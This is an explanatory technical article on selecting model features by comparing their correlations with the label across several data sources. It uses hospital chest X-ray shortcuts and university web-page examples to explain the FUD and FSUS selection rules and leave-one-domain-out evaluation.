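# Selecting features by comparing correlations across data sources: does it make models generalize better?

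## Why a feature can predict in one data source and fail in another

Feature selection is the choice of which measured inputs a predictive model may use. The ordinary procedure keeps the inputs that correlate most strongly with the quantity the model predicts. A stricter procedure compares several data sources, such as hospitals or universities, and keeps an input only if its correlation with that quantity holds in all of them. The aim is a model that still works on sources absent from its training data. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proposes one such procedure and illustrates the need for it with road signs. A classifier trained on many photographs from Florida, Wyoming and Alabama can do well in those states using only latitude and longitude, because signs rarely move, but the coordinates are useless in any other state.

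A *feature* is one measured input to a model, such as whether a given word occurs on a web page. The *label* is what the model has to predict, such as whether the page belongs to a professor or a student. A *domain* is one data source or setting with its own distribution of features and labels, such as one university's web pages.

For a feature and a label that each take only the values yes and no, Pearson's correlation coefficient needs three shares: *p*, the share of examples with the feature; *q*, the share with the positive label, also known as the base rate; and *r*, the share with both. Then

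$$\rho = \frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

The numerator measures how much more often the feature and the positive label occur together than they would if they were independent, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 0 means the feature is equally common among positives and negatives.

Suppose two universities each have 200 faculty pages and 800 student pages. At the first, the word "lab" occurs on 160 faculty pages and 80 student pages, so *p* is 0.24, *q* is 0.20, *r* is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.66. At the second, it occurs on 48 faculty pages and 192 student pages, which is 24% of each group, so the correlation is 0. Across all 2,000 pages, the correlation is 0.33. Someone who computed only this pooled correlation would think "lab" was a fairly good predictor and would not see that it is useless at the second university.

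*In-domain accuracy* is accuracy on new data from the training domains, and *out-of-domain accuracy* is accuracy on data from other domains. The *shift gap* is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy. For example, a model that is right on 90% of new pages from the universities in its training data and 78% of pages from other universities has a shift gap of −12 points. Instead of accuracy, medical studies often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

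### Four origins of a local correlation

The most obvious cause is that data collection leaves traces in the data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that public archives of chest X-rays each shrink their images and normalize the contrast in their own way before release, which leaves characteristic patterns of intensity. These patterns have nothing to do with lungs, but they predict illness if one archive holds mostly ill patients and another mostly healthy ones. The stray token "19" that Garg and colleagues found on student web pages is another such trace, left by the hour of download.

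A link between a feature and a label can also come from how the data were selected. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* reports an experiment with two types of lung cancer and data from several medical centres. When the training data contained only one of the two types from a given centre, the models made almost no errors on that type at that centre but more errors than before on the other type there. They had learned to associate the centre's artefacts with the only label that appeared with them in training.

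Sometimes a hidden third factor affects both the feature and the label, more strongly in some places than in others. In intensive care, more severe illness makes a patient more likely to have breathing tubes and chest drains, and also more likely to have a serious finding. Rafferty and Rajan warn that models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston archive drawn heavily from intensive care, may therefore associate these devices with particular diagnoses. That association does not help at an outpatient clinic, where hardly anyone has a tube.

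Finally, the populations may differ. In CheXpert, an archive from Stanford Hospital, pacemakers serve as a proxy for chronic heart disease. In a population where few heart patients receive pacemakers, a model relying on that proxy would miss most of them. A change in the base rate alone can also change the correlation. Suppose "lab" still occurs on 80% of faculty pages and 10% of student pages, as at the first invented university, but only 1% of the pages are faculty pages. The correlation then drops from 0.66 to 0.23.

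### The hospital X-ray case

Several of these origins appear together in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Base rates differed widely, with the pneumonia label on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. For the pneumonia task, they used the Indiana images only for testing. The AUC values were as follows.

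| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint network scored 0.931 on a mix of new images from both hospitals. On images from either hospital alone, it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital. So the extra performance came from telling the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the ranking scored 0.861.

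A separate network trained only to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but the network didn't need it. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated inpatient images from emergency-department images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates in the two departments were 41.1% and 32.8%.

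Zech and colleagues tested whether a network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia, since another network's ability to identify the hospital doesn't prove this. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them, keeping the overall rate at 5%. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, recognizing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, and the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

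The joint network still ranked patients usefully within a single hospital, and its 0.815 in Indiana was the highest of the three figures there. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885 and comparisons between models on that data are weak. Still, these results suggest that the popular summary, that the model recognized the hospital instead of the disease, goes a little too far. The clearest problem was the performance estimate, because 0.931 was far higher than the network could achieve at a new hospital.

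Newer work finds that images in larger archives also carry traces of their source. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of four public archives and converted them to one format and size. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the two upper corners, where most markers appear. A network still identified the source with a score of 99.28%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The score was 98.96% when only heart and lung tissue remained, and still above 88% when only the outlines of organs and bones remained. Removing known markers therefore does not stop a network from identifying where an image came from.

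Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs to diagnose disease on each of four image archives, then tested every trained network on all four. Networks trained on the NIH archive had AUC values of 0.87 to 0.92 on new NIH images, 0.72 to 0.90 on images from a Spanish hospital, and 0.48 to 0.54, about the level of guessing, on images from Stanford. Performance depended more on which archives were used for training and testing than on the network design. The fall to the level of guessing probably has other causes besides learned shortcuts, since the archives also differ in how they prepare images and in the programs that extract labels from radiologists' reports. But different labelling programs cannot fully explain it, because the Boston and Stanford archives use the same one, and networks trained on Boston images did hardly better than chance on Stanford images.

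The misleading cue may also be a real disease. *RoentMod* presents a tool that adds a synthetic finding to a real X-ray without changing the rest of the image, and uses it to show that models that detect several diseases at once rely on one disease as a sign of another. Adding the edited images to the training data removed that shortcut.

### Why training adopts such features and a random split hides them

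Ordinary training on pooled data, known as empirical risk minimization, picks the model with the lowest average error over all training examples. It does not account for how evenly a feature works across domains. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) notes, it therefore uses any feature that is informative on average, even if the feature's relation to the label changes between domains.

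A standard test case from that paper uses coloured handwritten digits. The digit's shape gives the right label for 75% of the images in every domain, while the link between colour and label varies. If colour is right for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in another of equal size, a classifier that uses colour errs on 15% of the training images and one that uses shape errs on 25%, so training favours the colour classifier. In a new domain where colour is right for only 10% of the images, the colour classifier errs on 90% and the shape classifier still errs on 25%.

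The usual safeguard is to set aside a random part of the data for testing. This guards against overfitting, where a model has in effect memorized its training examples, but not against a local correlation, because every domain appears in both parts. Each hospital's images, with the same scanners, markers and base rate, make up about the same proportion of the training part and the test part. A feature with a correlation of 0.66 in the training part will therefore have a correlation of about 0.66 in the test part. Zech and colleagues took the usual precautions by keeping all images of an NIH or Mount Sinai patient in the same part and stopping training once performance on separate tuning data no longer improved, but the figure of 0.931 still comes from a random split. Collecting more data from the same hospitals, or repeating the random split many times, only makes the estimate of in-domain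 accuracy more precise.

Data from a new domain make a better test, but an average over them can still hide the harm done by local correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four archives and tested them on a fifth. Models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the new archive, with a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for images on which this relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the new archive, on which models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60. A search with that aim tends to find something, but they scored the subset with models that had played no part in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation.

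### Which of two coinciding features a classifier learns

In many training sets, two features coincide so closely that a classifier could use either to predict the label, so the training error does not determine which one it learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial data from two hidden features, a "core" feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was no more reliable. They then made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input, and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

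When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even if it was the less predictive of the two. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it. An image network given pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label also relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain why image models so often rely on the background.

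The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports an earlier experiment on which features are "easy" for networks. The networks relied on colour over scale, scale over shape and shape over orientation, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. There is no agreed measure of availability, though. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews several, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary and how well a linear probe can detect the feature in an untrained network. It predicts that these measures will agree closely except in specially constructed cases. Availability and predictivity are also not independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available the more strongly it correlated with the true label.

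How well correlations indicate which features a model will use depends on the type of model. They are a fair guide for a linear model whose inputs are a list of words. A deep network may rely on a feature that is easier to extract than the best predictor, and ranking features by correlation will not identify that feature.

### Spurious and idiosyncratic features

Published work often does not distinguish between the relevant terms. Hermann and colleagues call "spurious" and "shortcut" largely synonymous, and *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses "spurious" for any feature whose relation to the label changes across domains. Anyone who selects features by comparing correlations needs to distinguish idiosyncratic features from spurious correlations. A feature is *idiosyncratic* if its correlation with the label is strong in some domains and weak, absent or reversed in others, which can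 be observed with data from several domains. A correlation is *spurious* if it comes from how the data arose and there is no reason to expect it in other domains. Correlations alone cannot establish that a correlation is spurious, because that requires a judgement about causes.

The word "delicious" shows how a feature can be idiosyncratic without being spurious. It correlates with high ratings in restaurant reviews, but it hardly ever occurs in vacuum cleaner reviews, where its correlation with the rating is close to zero. People write "delicious" when they liked the food, so the correlation should hold for restaurants in any other city. Selecting only features that correlate strongly with the rating in every domain would exclude the word.

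Zech and colleagues describe the reverse, a spurious feature that can predict well across hospitals. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest tube, so X-rays with that diagnosis often show a tube. A classifier that detects tubes might do well in every hospital that uses them, but miss emergency patients with a collapsed lung who don't have a tube yet. The link is spurious because it comes from X-rays taken after treatment began. Since it isn't idiosyncratic to one hospital, comparing hospitals will not expose it, which is a limit of the method.

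### Prediction with and without data from the target

*Domain generalization* means training on several domains to predict well in a new one from which no data were available. In *domain adaptation*, the learner has some data from the target domain, often without labels. Garg and colleagues define domain generalization strictly, giving the learner no labelled or unlabelled examples from the test domain.

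How one can handle an idiosyncratic feature depends on what data one has from the target domain. With labelled examples, one can measure the feature's correlation with the label there and use the feature accordingly, even if the correlation has reversed sign. With unlabelled examples, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that predictions from *stable* features, those whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, can be used in place of the missing labels. The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent of each other within each class of a domain. With no target data, the only statistical evidence about the target is how much the correlation varies among the available domains. To draw a conclusion from that variation, one has to assume that the target resembles those domains in some respect. Garg and colleagues assume that past and future domains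 are drawn from one common distribution. They concede that some such restriction is unavoidable, since nobody should expect an algorithm to recognize a yield sign if it has never seen one or anything like it.

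## Dividing the data into domains and holding some out

A useful division into domains varies the incidental details of how the data were collected while keeping the relation we want to learn the same. Otherwise, we can't use the variation among these domains to learn about a new one. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares this to a natural experiment in which one domain is the control group and the others are treatment groups. The inputs differ between domains, but the causal mechanisms are the same.

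*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) states exactly what it means for the relation to stay the same. The label must arise from its direct causes by the same rule in every domain, and the remaining random influences must have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of those causes. This requirement fails if one university lists postdocs as faculty and another lists them as students. The word "postdoc" then looks idiosyncratic only because the two universities label people differently. Making the labels consistent before comparing correlations fixes this.

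### What each division can expose

| Divide by | Can expose | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Local markers, page templates and customs | Anything the institutions share, such as one download program |
| Place | Cues from the surroundings, such as the coordinates of road signs | Changes over time |
| Time | Dates, old file formats and passing fashions | Anything constant over the whole period |
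| Device | Traces of a scanner or camera model | Differences in patients or labelling between users of the same device |
| Author | Personal phrases and favourite topics | Conventions of the website or profession |

The best unit for dividing the data is usually the one that will change when the model is used. Dividing by hospital suits a model that will be used at new hospitals, and dividing by time suits one that will be used on next year's data. Finer units can also matter. For example, treating Mount Sinai as one domain hides the differences between its inpatient and emergency departments.

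### Artefacts that every domain shares

Comparing domains cannot detect a spurious cue that correlates with the label in the same way in all of them, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The token "19" would also have passed this comparison if the download program had fetched every university's student pages at 7 pm (19:00).

*Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (Leng, Tang and Bian, 2022) gives an example with pictures of cats and lions, divided into domains by background. Nearly all the cats are silvery white and all the lions are tan, so body colour predicts the animal both indoors and on grassland, but it fails once the test data contain many golden cats. Leng and colleagues made up 12 such examples and repeatedly drew six of them. In random draws, colour gave the right answer for 86% of the examples and background for 68%.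 When they chose draws with more varied backgrounds, background fell to 50%, no better than guessing, but colour stayed at 85%. Choosing draws with more varied animals lowered colour to 77%. The test is tiny, but it shows why dividing the data by background does little against a cue in the animals themselves.

Testing on a held-out domain may not reveal the problem either, because the held-out domain often has the same artefact. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) assumes that sources have nothing in common beyond the invariant part, and acknowledges that observational data alone cannot falsify this assumption. One therefore has to find out how the data were produced. It helps to check that at least two domains differ at each step, such as the choice of cases, the device, the file format and the labelling. If all the domains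 share a step, comparing them does not protect against artefacts from that step.

For the same reason, adding a source unlike the others helps more than adding another similar one. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) simulates cases in which two sets of features both look invariant across two domains, and adding a third domain rules one out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that if the spurious features depend on the label in the same way in every domain, no amount of data can identify the invariant ones. In their simulations, increasing the difference between domains from 0.1 to 0.6 on their scale raised the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%.

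Their evidence from real images is weaker. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and gender was the spurious cue. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was higher in the setting they call more diverse. It rose from 76% to 89% with pooled training, and from 82% to 90% with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes a model when the best classifier on its learned features differs between domains. But the spurious cue was also weaker in that setting, which probably explains much of both gains.

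Zhou and colleagues also suggest a simple check before any training. For each feature *j*, compute the correlation with the label in each domain *e*, and take the range

$$v_j = \max_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)} - \min_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)}.$$

If the median range across features is small, they advise collecting more varied domains instead of more data from similar ones. But small samples inflate this range. With four domains of about 180 pages each, roughly the size of the university training data Garg and colleagues used, a word unrelated to the label in every domain would have a range of about 0.15 by chance.

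### Data without domain marks

Data are often pooled with no record of their source. As a direction for further work, Garg and colleagues suggest clustering such data, or splitting them on a variable, so that the parts differ in ways an expert believes resemble future changes. Some of the training data could then be used to test a proposed split. The expert's judgement matters because clusters follow whatever varies most in the data, which may be the topic or even the label.

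Another approach infers the domains from the mistakes of a biased reference model. It trains an ordinary classifier, assumes that the classifier has learned the spurious cue, and uses its mistakes to separate examples where the cue agrees with the label from those where it does not. With the coloured digits described earlier, an ideal split would put the images whose colour matches the label in one domain and the rest in the other. Colour would predict the label correctly for 100% of the images in the first domain and 0% in the second, while shape would do so for 75% in both. Giving extra weight to examples the reference model already classifies confidently can make it rely more on the cue, since networks often learn easy cues first.

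The approach depends on the reference model having learned the spurious cue and not the stable feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that one cannot tell from the pooled data which feature is spurious. Their example has two domains of equal size and two features, which one can think of as the shape and colour of a digit. The pooled data look like this.

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
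|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

These shares could arise if shape matched the label in 75% of examples in both domains, while colour matched in 80% of examples in one and 90% in the other. They could also arise if colour matched in 85% of examples in both domains, while shape matched in 80% in one and 70% in the other. Shape is the stable feature in the first case and colour in the second. Computing the shares separately for each domain would distinguish the two cases, but without domain marks the data are identical. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative explanation exists for pooled data in general, so any method that infers domains from features and labels alone needs a further assumption.

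They also built both versions as image datasets and tested EIIL, a method that infers domains from a reference model. Where shape was stable, EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy in a new domain, compared with 14.5% for pooled training. Where colour was stable, EIIL reached 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for pooled training. IRM, which was given the true domains, reached 66.4% where shape was stable and 84.7% where colour was stable.

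Lin and colleagues answer their own objection by pointing out that data usually come with other information, such as the time and coordinates of a photograph or the date of a record. Their method, ZIN, uses such a variable to search for the split across which the model's features are least stable, and trains the model to do well despite that split. They show that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this to work. Splitting on the variable must never change the relation between the stable features and the label, and for every spurious feature, some split must reveal a change in its relation to the label.

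The splitting variable must not be a direct cause or an effect of the label. If patients are split by whether they later received antibiotics for pneumonia, nearly everyone in one group has pneumonia and hardly anyone in the other does, so even a genuine sign of the disease correlates only weakly with the label within each group.

The experiments broadly support this reply. In a task of classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when it split by location and 62.5% when it split by climate, against 58.3% for pooled training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to its carrying information about land cover itself. EIIL also did well, at 64.8%. In another task, the label was whether a celebrity is smiling, and gender was the spurious cue. Splitting on one other annotation left the worst test accuracy at 47.6%, the same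 as pooled training, but splitting on seven raised it to 67.3%. IRM with access to gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which may partly be an effect of smiling, so the set does not clearly meet Lin and colleagues' own condition.

The way one divides a variable into domains may also matter. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950, then tested them on newer houses. IRM with five ten-year domains had a mean squared error of 0.446, only slightly better than the 0.476 from pooled training. ZIN, which chose its own split by year of construction, had an error of 0.334, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

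For graph data, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) derives minimal assumptions under which learning can work without domain marks or extra variables. Such assumptions need checking, which is hard. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether constructed domains relate to the label only through the features. It compares how much information the domain gives about the label with how much it gives about a model's predictions, and treats a difference near zero as a good sign. But a difference near zero is weak evidence. With the coloured digits, half the labels are positive in every domain, so both quantities are zero even though the link between colour and label changes between domains.

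### Testing on a domain left out

Once the domains are fixed, the test should imitate the arrival of a new one. The following protocol does this.

1. Hold out one domain. If it shares patients, authors or equipment with another domain, and the new domains will not, hold out both.
2. Use only the remaining domains for every step that depends on the data, including the choice of vocabulary, the scaling of measurements and the selection of features.
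3. Choose the correlation threshold, or the number of features, by leaving out each remaining domain in turn.
4. With that setting, select features again on all the remaining domains, train the model, and score it once on the held-out domain.
5. In the same round, train and score two baselines. One is pooled training on all features, and the other is pooled training on an equally large set of features chosen by overall correlation.
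6. Repeat this for every domain and report each result separately.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes the three rules in their test suite, DomainBed. The first is to tune on a random 20% of each training domain, which favours settings that exploit local correlations. The second is to tune on the test domain itself, and is called the "oracle" because nobody has that information in real use. The third is leave-one-domain-out validation, as in step 3.

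This validation needs at least four domains, because one is held out for the test, another is held out for tuning, and comparing correlations takes at least two more. With only three, one has to fix the threshold in advance. The problem is common, since Wang, Wu and Zhang count only three to six domains in each of the seven DomainBed datasets in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*. They also prove that a small error on new domains requires a minimum number of training domains.

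Both baselines are necessary. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully run pooled training matched or beat the specialized algorithms they tested, so a new method has to be compared with well-tuned pooled training. But a selected set of features may do better because using fewer features reduces overfitting, whichever ones are kept. The baseline of equal size separates the effect of using fewer features from the effect of which features are chosen. Garg and colleagues used such a baseline, choosing words by their overall correlation with the label.

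An average over the held-out domains can hide failures in a single domain or in subgroups within a domain. Differences in base rate between domains can also mislead. In the data used by Garg and colleagues, about 22% of the training pages and 47% of the test pages belonged to faculty. A classifier that uses no features and always predicts "student" would score 78% on the training universities and 53% on the test universities, a shift gap of −25 points. Garg and colleagues therefore reported the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on the two classes, which is 50% for this classifier on both the training and test universities.

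### Why selection has to happen inside each round

A common mistake is to select features once on all the data and then hold out domains only when training the classifier. Suppose that four universities each have 100 pages, half of them by faculty, and that 1,600 words unrelated to the label each occur on about half the pages. At any one university, a word's correlation with "faculty" is about equally likely to be positive or negative by chance.

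If someone keeps only the words with a positive correlation at all four universities, about 1,600 × (1/2)⁴ = 100 words remain. They then hold out the fourth university and train a classifier that labels a page "faculty" when it contains more than half of these words. The classifier will be right on more than three quarters of the held-out pages, because every word was chosen partly for its positive correlation there. It will be right on only half of the pages from a fifth university.

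If the selection uses only the first three universities, about 200 words pass. At the fourth university, about half of these words correlate positively with the label and half negatively, so accuracy there is about 50%, which is the correct estimate for useless words.

Real idiosyncratic features cause the same leak. If "19" predicts student pages at three universities but not at the fourth, a selection that uses all four removes it, and the test result at the fourth looks better than it would if that university had been new. Garg and colleagues describe training new classifiers for each round of validation among their four training universities, but they do not mention repeating the selection. Any resulting leak would not affect their main test, which used universities absent from the training data.

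## Selecting features by their correlations across domains

Once the user has divided the data into domains and held one out, selecting the features takes very little computation. Garg and colleagues (AISTATS 2021) call their rule *FUD*, for "feature selection using domains". It works with yes-or-no features and labels. The user sets a correlation threshold β and a target error rate ε, and the rule runs as follows.

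1. If fewer than ε/2 of all training examples are positive, or fewer than ε/2 are negative, stop and always predict the more common label.
2. Compute the correlation of every feature with the label, separately in each training domain.
3. Keep a feature only if its absolute correlation is at least β in every one of these domains.
4. Using only the features that remain, find a classifier from a chosen family that labels every training example correctly. If there is none, report failure.

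With $\hat\rho_j^{(e)}$ for the measured correlation of feature *j* in domain *e*, the set of features that step 3 keeps is

$$R = \{\, j : \min_e |\hat\rho_j^{(e)}| \ge \beta \,\}.$$

Step 1 handles the case where selection is unnecessary. If ε is 0.1 and only 4% of the examples are positive, always predicting "negative" is already good enough. Step 4 relies on the theory's assumption that labels have no errors. With real labels, one would train a classifier in the ordinary way on the features in *R*. The other steps take little computation. The data Garg and colleagues used, with four universities and 547 words, require only 2,188 correlations.

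A weak correlation in one domain is enough to remove a feature, however strong the correlation is elsewhere. Adding a domain can therefore shrink the selected set but never enlarge it. This is useful if the new domain shows that a feature is predictive only in some domains, but harmful if a good feature looks weak there because the sample is small.

For their experiments, Garg and colleagues used a version called *FSUS*, which gives each feature a score instead of a pass or fail:

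$$s_j = |\hat\rho_j| - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sd}\big(\hat\rho_j^{(1)}, \dots, \hat\rho_j^{(d)}\big).$$

Here $\hat\rho_j$ is the correlation over all training data together, *d* is the number of training domains, and sd is the standard deviation of the *d* separate correlations. The number α sets how heavily variation counts against a feature, and Garg and colleagues used α = 2. The user chooses how many of the highest-scoring features to keep. With α = 0, the score is just the overall correlation, so FSUS includes ordinary feature selection as a special case.

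On a chart with each word's overall correlation on the horizontal axis and its standard deviation on the vertical axis, the selected words lie outside two diagonal lines that form a V. The value of α sets the slope of the lines, and the number of words to select sets how far apart they are.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four universities, A to D, each contribute the same number of pages. The positive label is "faculty", so a negative correlation means that a word is typical of student pages. For simplicity, the overall correlation is the mean of the four universities' correlations. In real data it can differ from that mean, especially when base rates differ between domains.

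| Word | A | B | C | D | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest absolute value | FSUS score, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "student" | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.490 | 0.022 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| "19" | −0.70 | −0.65 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.375 | 0.301 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| "office" | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Ordinary selection by overall correlation ranks "student" first, "19" second and "office" third. A classifier limited to two words would use "student" and "19", so it would rely partly on the hour when the pages were downloaded.

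FSUS subtracts twice the standard deviation. For "19", this gives 0.375 − 2 × 0.301 = −0.23, which puts it last. "Student" and "office" lose only about 0.04 each, so "office" moves up to second. FUD selects the same features with a threshold of 0.15, because "19" has a correlation of only 0.05 at university C, while "office" never falls below 0.18.

The standard deviation here divides by the number of domains. Some software divides by one less than that. With four domains, this makes every standard deviation about 15% larger, which has the same effect as raising α from 2 to 2.3. The score of "19" would then be −0.32. The order of the three words stays the same, but scores from two programs may not be comparable.

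### Features that change sign

FUD uses only absolute correlations, so it can't distinguish a feature whose correlation has the same sign in every domain from one whose correlation changes sign. Suppose faculty at A and B list the theses they have supervised, while at C and D it is mostly students who write about their theses. The word "thesis" might then have correlations of 0.40, 0.35, −0.38 and −0.41.

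The smallest absolute value is 0.35, so FUD keeps the word at β = 0.15 and would keep it even at a threshold that removed "office". But finding "thesis" on a page from a fifth university doesn't help us predict whether the page's author is a professor or a student unless we also know which custom that university follows. FSUS rejects the word because its mean correlation is −0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.386, which gives it a score of −0.76, the lowest of the four words.

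FSUS detects the reversal only because it takes the standard deviation of the signed correlations. Without their signs, the correlations are 0.40, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.41, which look very stable. If the average also uses these unsigned values, "thesis" scores 0.34 and ranks above "office".

The harm a reversing feature does depends on the classifier. In this example the positive and negative correlations almost cancel, so a linear model trained on all four universities would probably give "thesis" little weight on its own. A decision tree could split on another word that indicates the university, then use "thesis" in opposite directions on the two branches. In other cases the correlations don't cancel. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) analyses a model in which a domain-specific feature's correlation varies from positive to negative but is positive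 overall. If a feature's correlation were 0.40 at three universities and −0.40 at the fourth, the mean would be 0.20, which is enough for pooled training to use the feature. FUD would keep this feature at any threshold up to 0.40, while the feature's FSUS score would be −0.49.

A simple fix is to require in step 3 that the correlation reach β with the same sign in every domain. In the situation that the theory of FUD describes, good features have the same correlation in every domain, so this check would not remove any of them, and it seems hard to justify using FUD without it.

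### Two earlier methods

The idea of judging a feature by its worst domain is older than FUD. *Exploiting Domain Structure for Named Entity Recognition* (Jiang and Zhai, 2006) used it to find gene names in biological abstracts, with each species as a domain. Fly genes often have descriptive names such as "wingless", while a yeast gene may be called something like "tL(CAA)G3". The ending "-less" is therefore a cue specific to flies, but nearby words such as "expression" and "encode" indicate a gene in any species.

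Jiang and Zhai trained a logistic regression model on each species separately and ranked the features by the absolute value of their weights. They then ordered the features by their worst rank in any training species, so a feature that ranks 10th for flies and 5,000th for mice is treated as ranking 5,000th.

They let features near the top of the list have large weights in the final model and pushed the weights of those further down towards zero. They preferred this to cutting the list at a fixed length, because a cut would count all features above it equally and ignore correlations among the features. The weight of the feature in place *r* had a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance $a/r^{1/b}$. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 2, the variance is 20 for the feature in first place, 2 for the 100th and 0.2 for the 10,000th. A larger *b* makes the decline more gradual.

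Jiang and Zhai trained on two species and tested on the third. The F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names found, rose from 0.508 to 0.544 on yeast, from 0.422 to 0.461 on mice and from 0.166 to 0.225 on flies. The comparison model used all features with the same prior for each, so these gains alone don't show that the worst-rank ordering was responsible. They also put three ordinary rankings through the same prior, and the worst-rank ordering did better at every value of *b* they plotted, which is stronger evidence. The evidence is still modest, because they had only two training species at a time and the gene labels came from automatic string matching.

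Like FUD, ranking by absolute weight does not detect reversals. If we rank the four invented words by absolute correlation at each university, the worst rank of "student" is 2, that of "thesis" is 3, and "office" and "19" tie at 4. Another weakness is that a word's rank depends on the other words being ranked, which is why "office" and "19" tie here. In a real vocabulary many words would have correlations above 0.05, so "19" would fall much further at C and D than "office" does.

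Foster, Kakade and Salakhutdinov (2011), in *Domain Adaptation*, came closer to FSUS. They give a striking example of the problem. A model that had learned to distinguish a handwritten 2 from the other even digits had an error rate of about 0.5% on that task, but 35% when it had to distinguish a 2 from the odd digits. They treat each comparison, such as 2 against 4, as a domain, and estimate how useful a feature is in each. Then they compute Student's *T*-statistic, which is the mean over the domains divided by its standard error:

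$$T_j = \frac{\hat\mu_j}{\hat\sigma_j/\sqrt{d}}.$$

Foster and colleagues use covariances of features scaled to a common size, but the idea also applies to correlations. For the invented words, the absolute *T*-values are 38 for "student", 16 for "office", 2.2 for "19" and 0.04 for "thesis", which puts the words in the same order as FSUS does.

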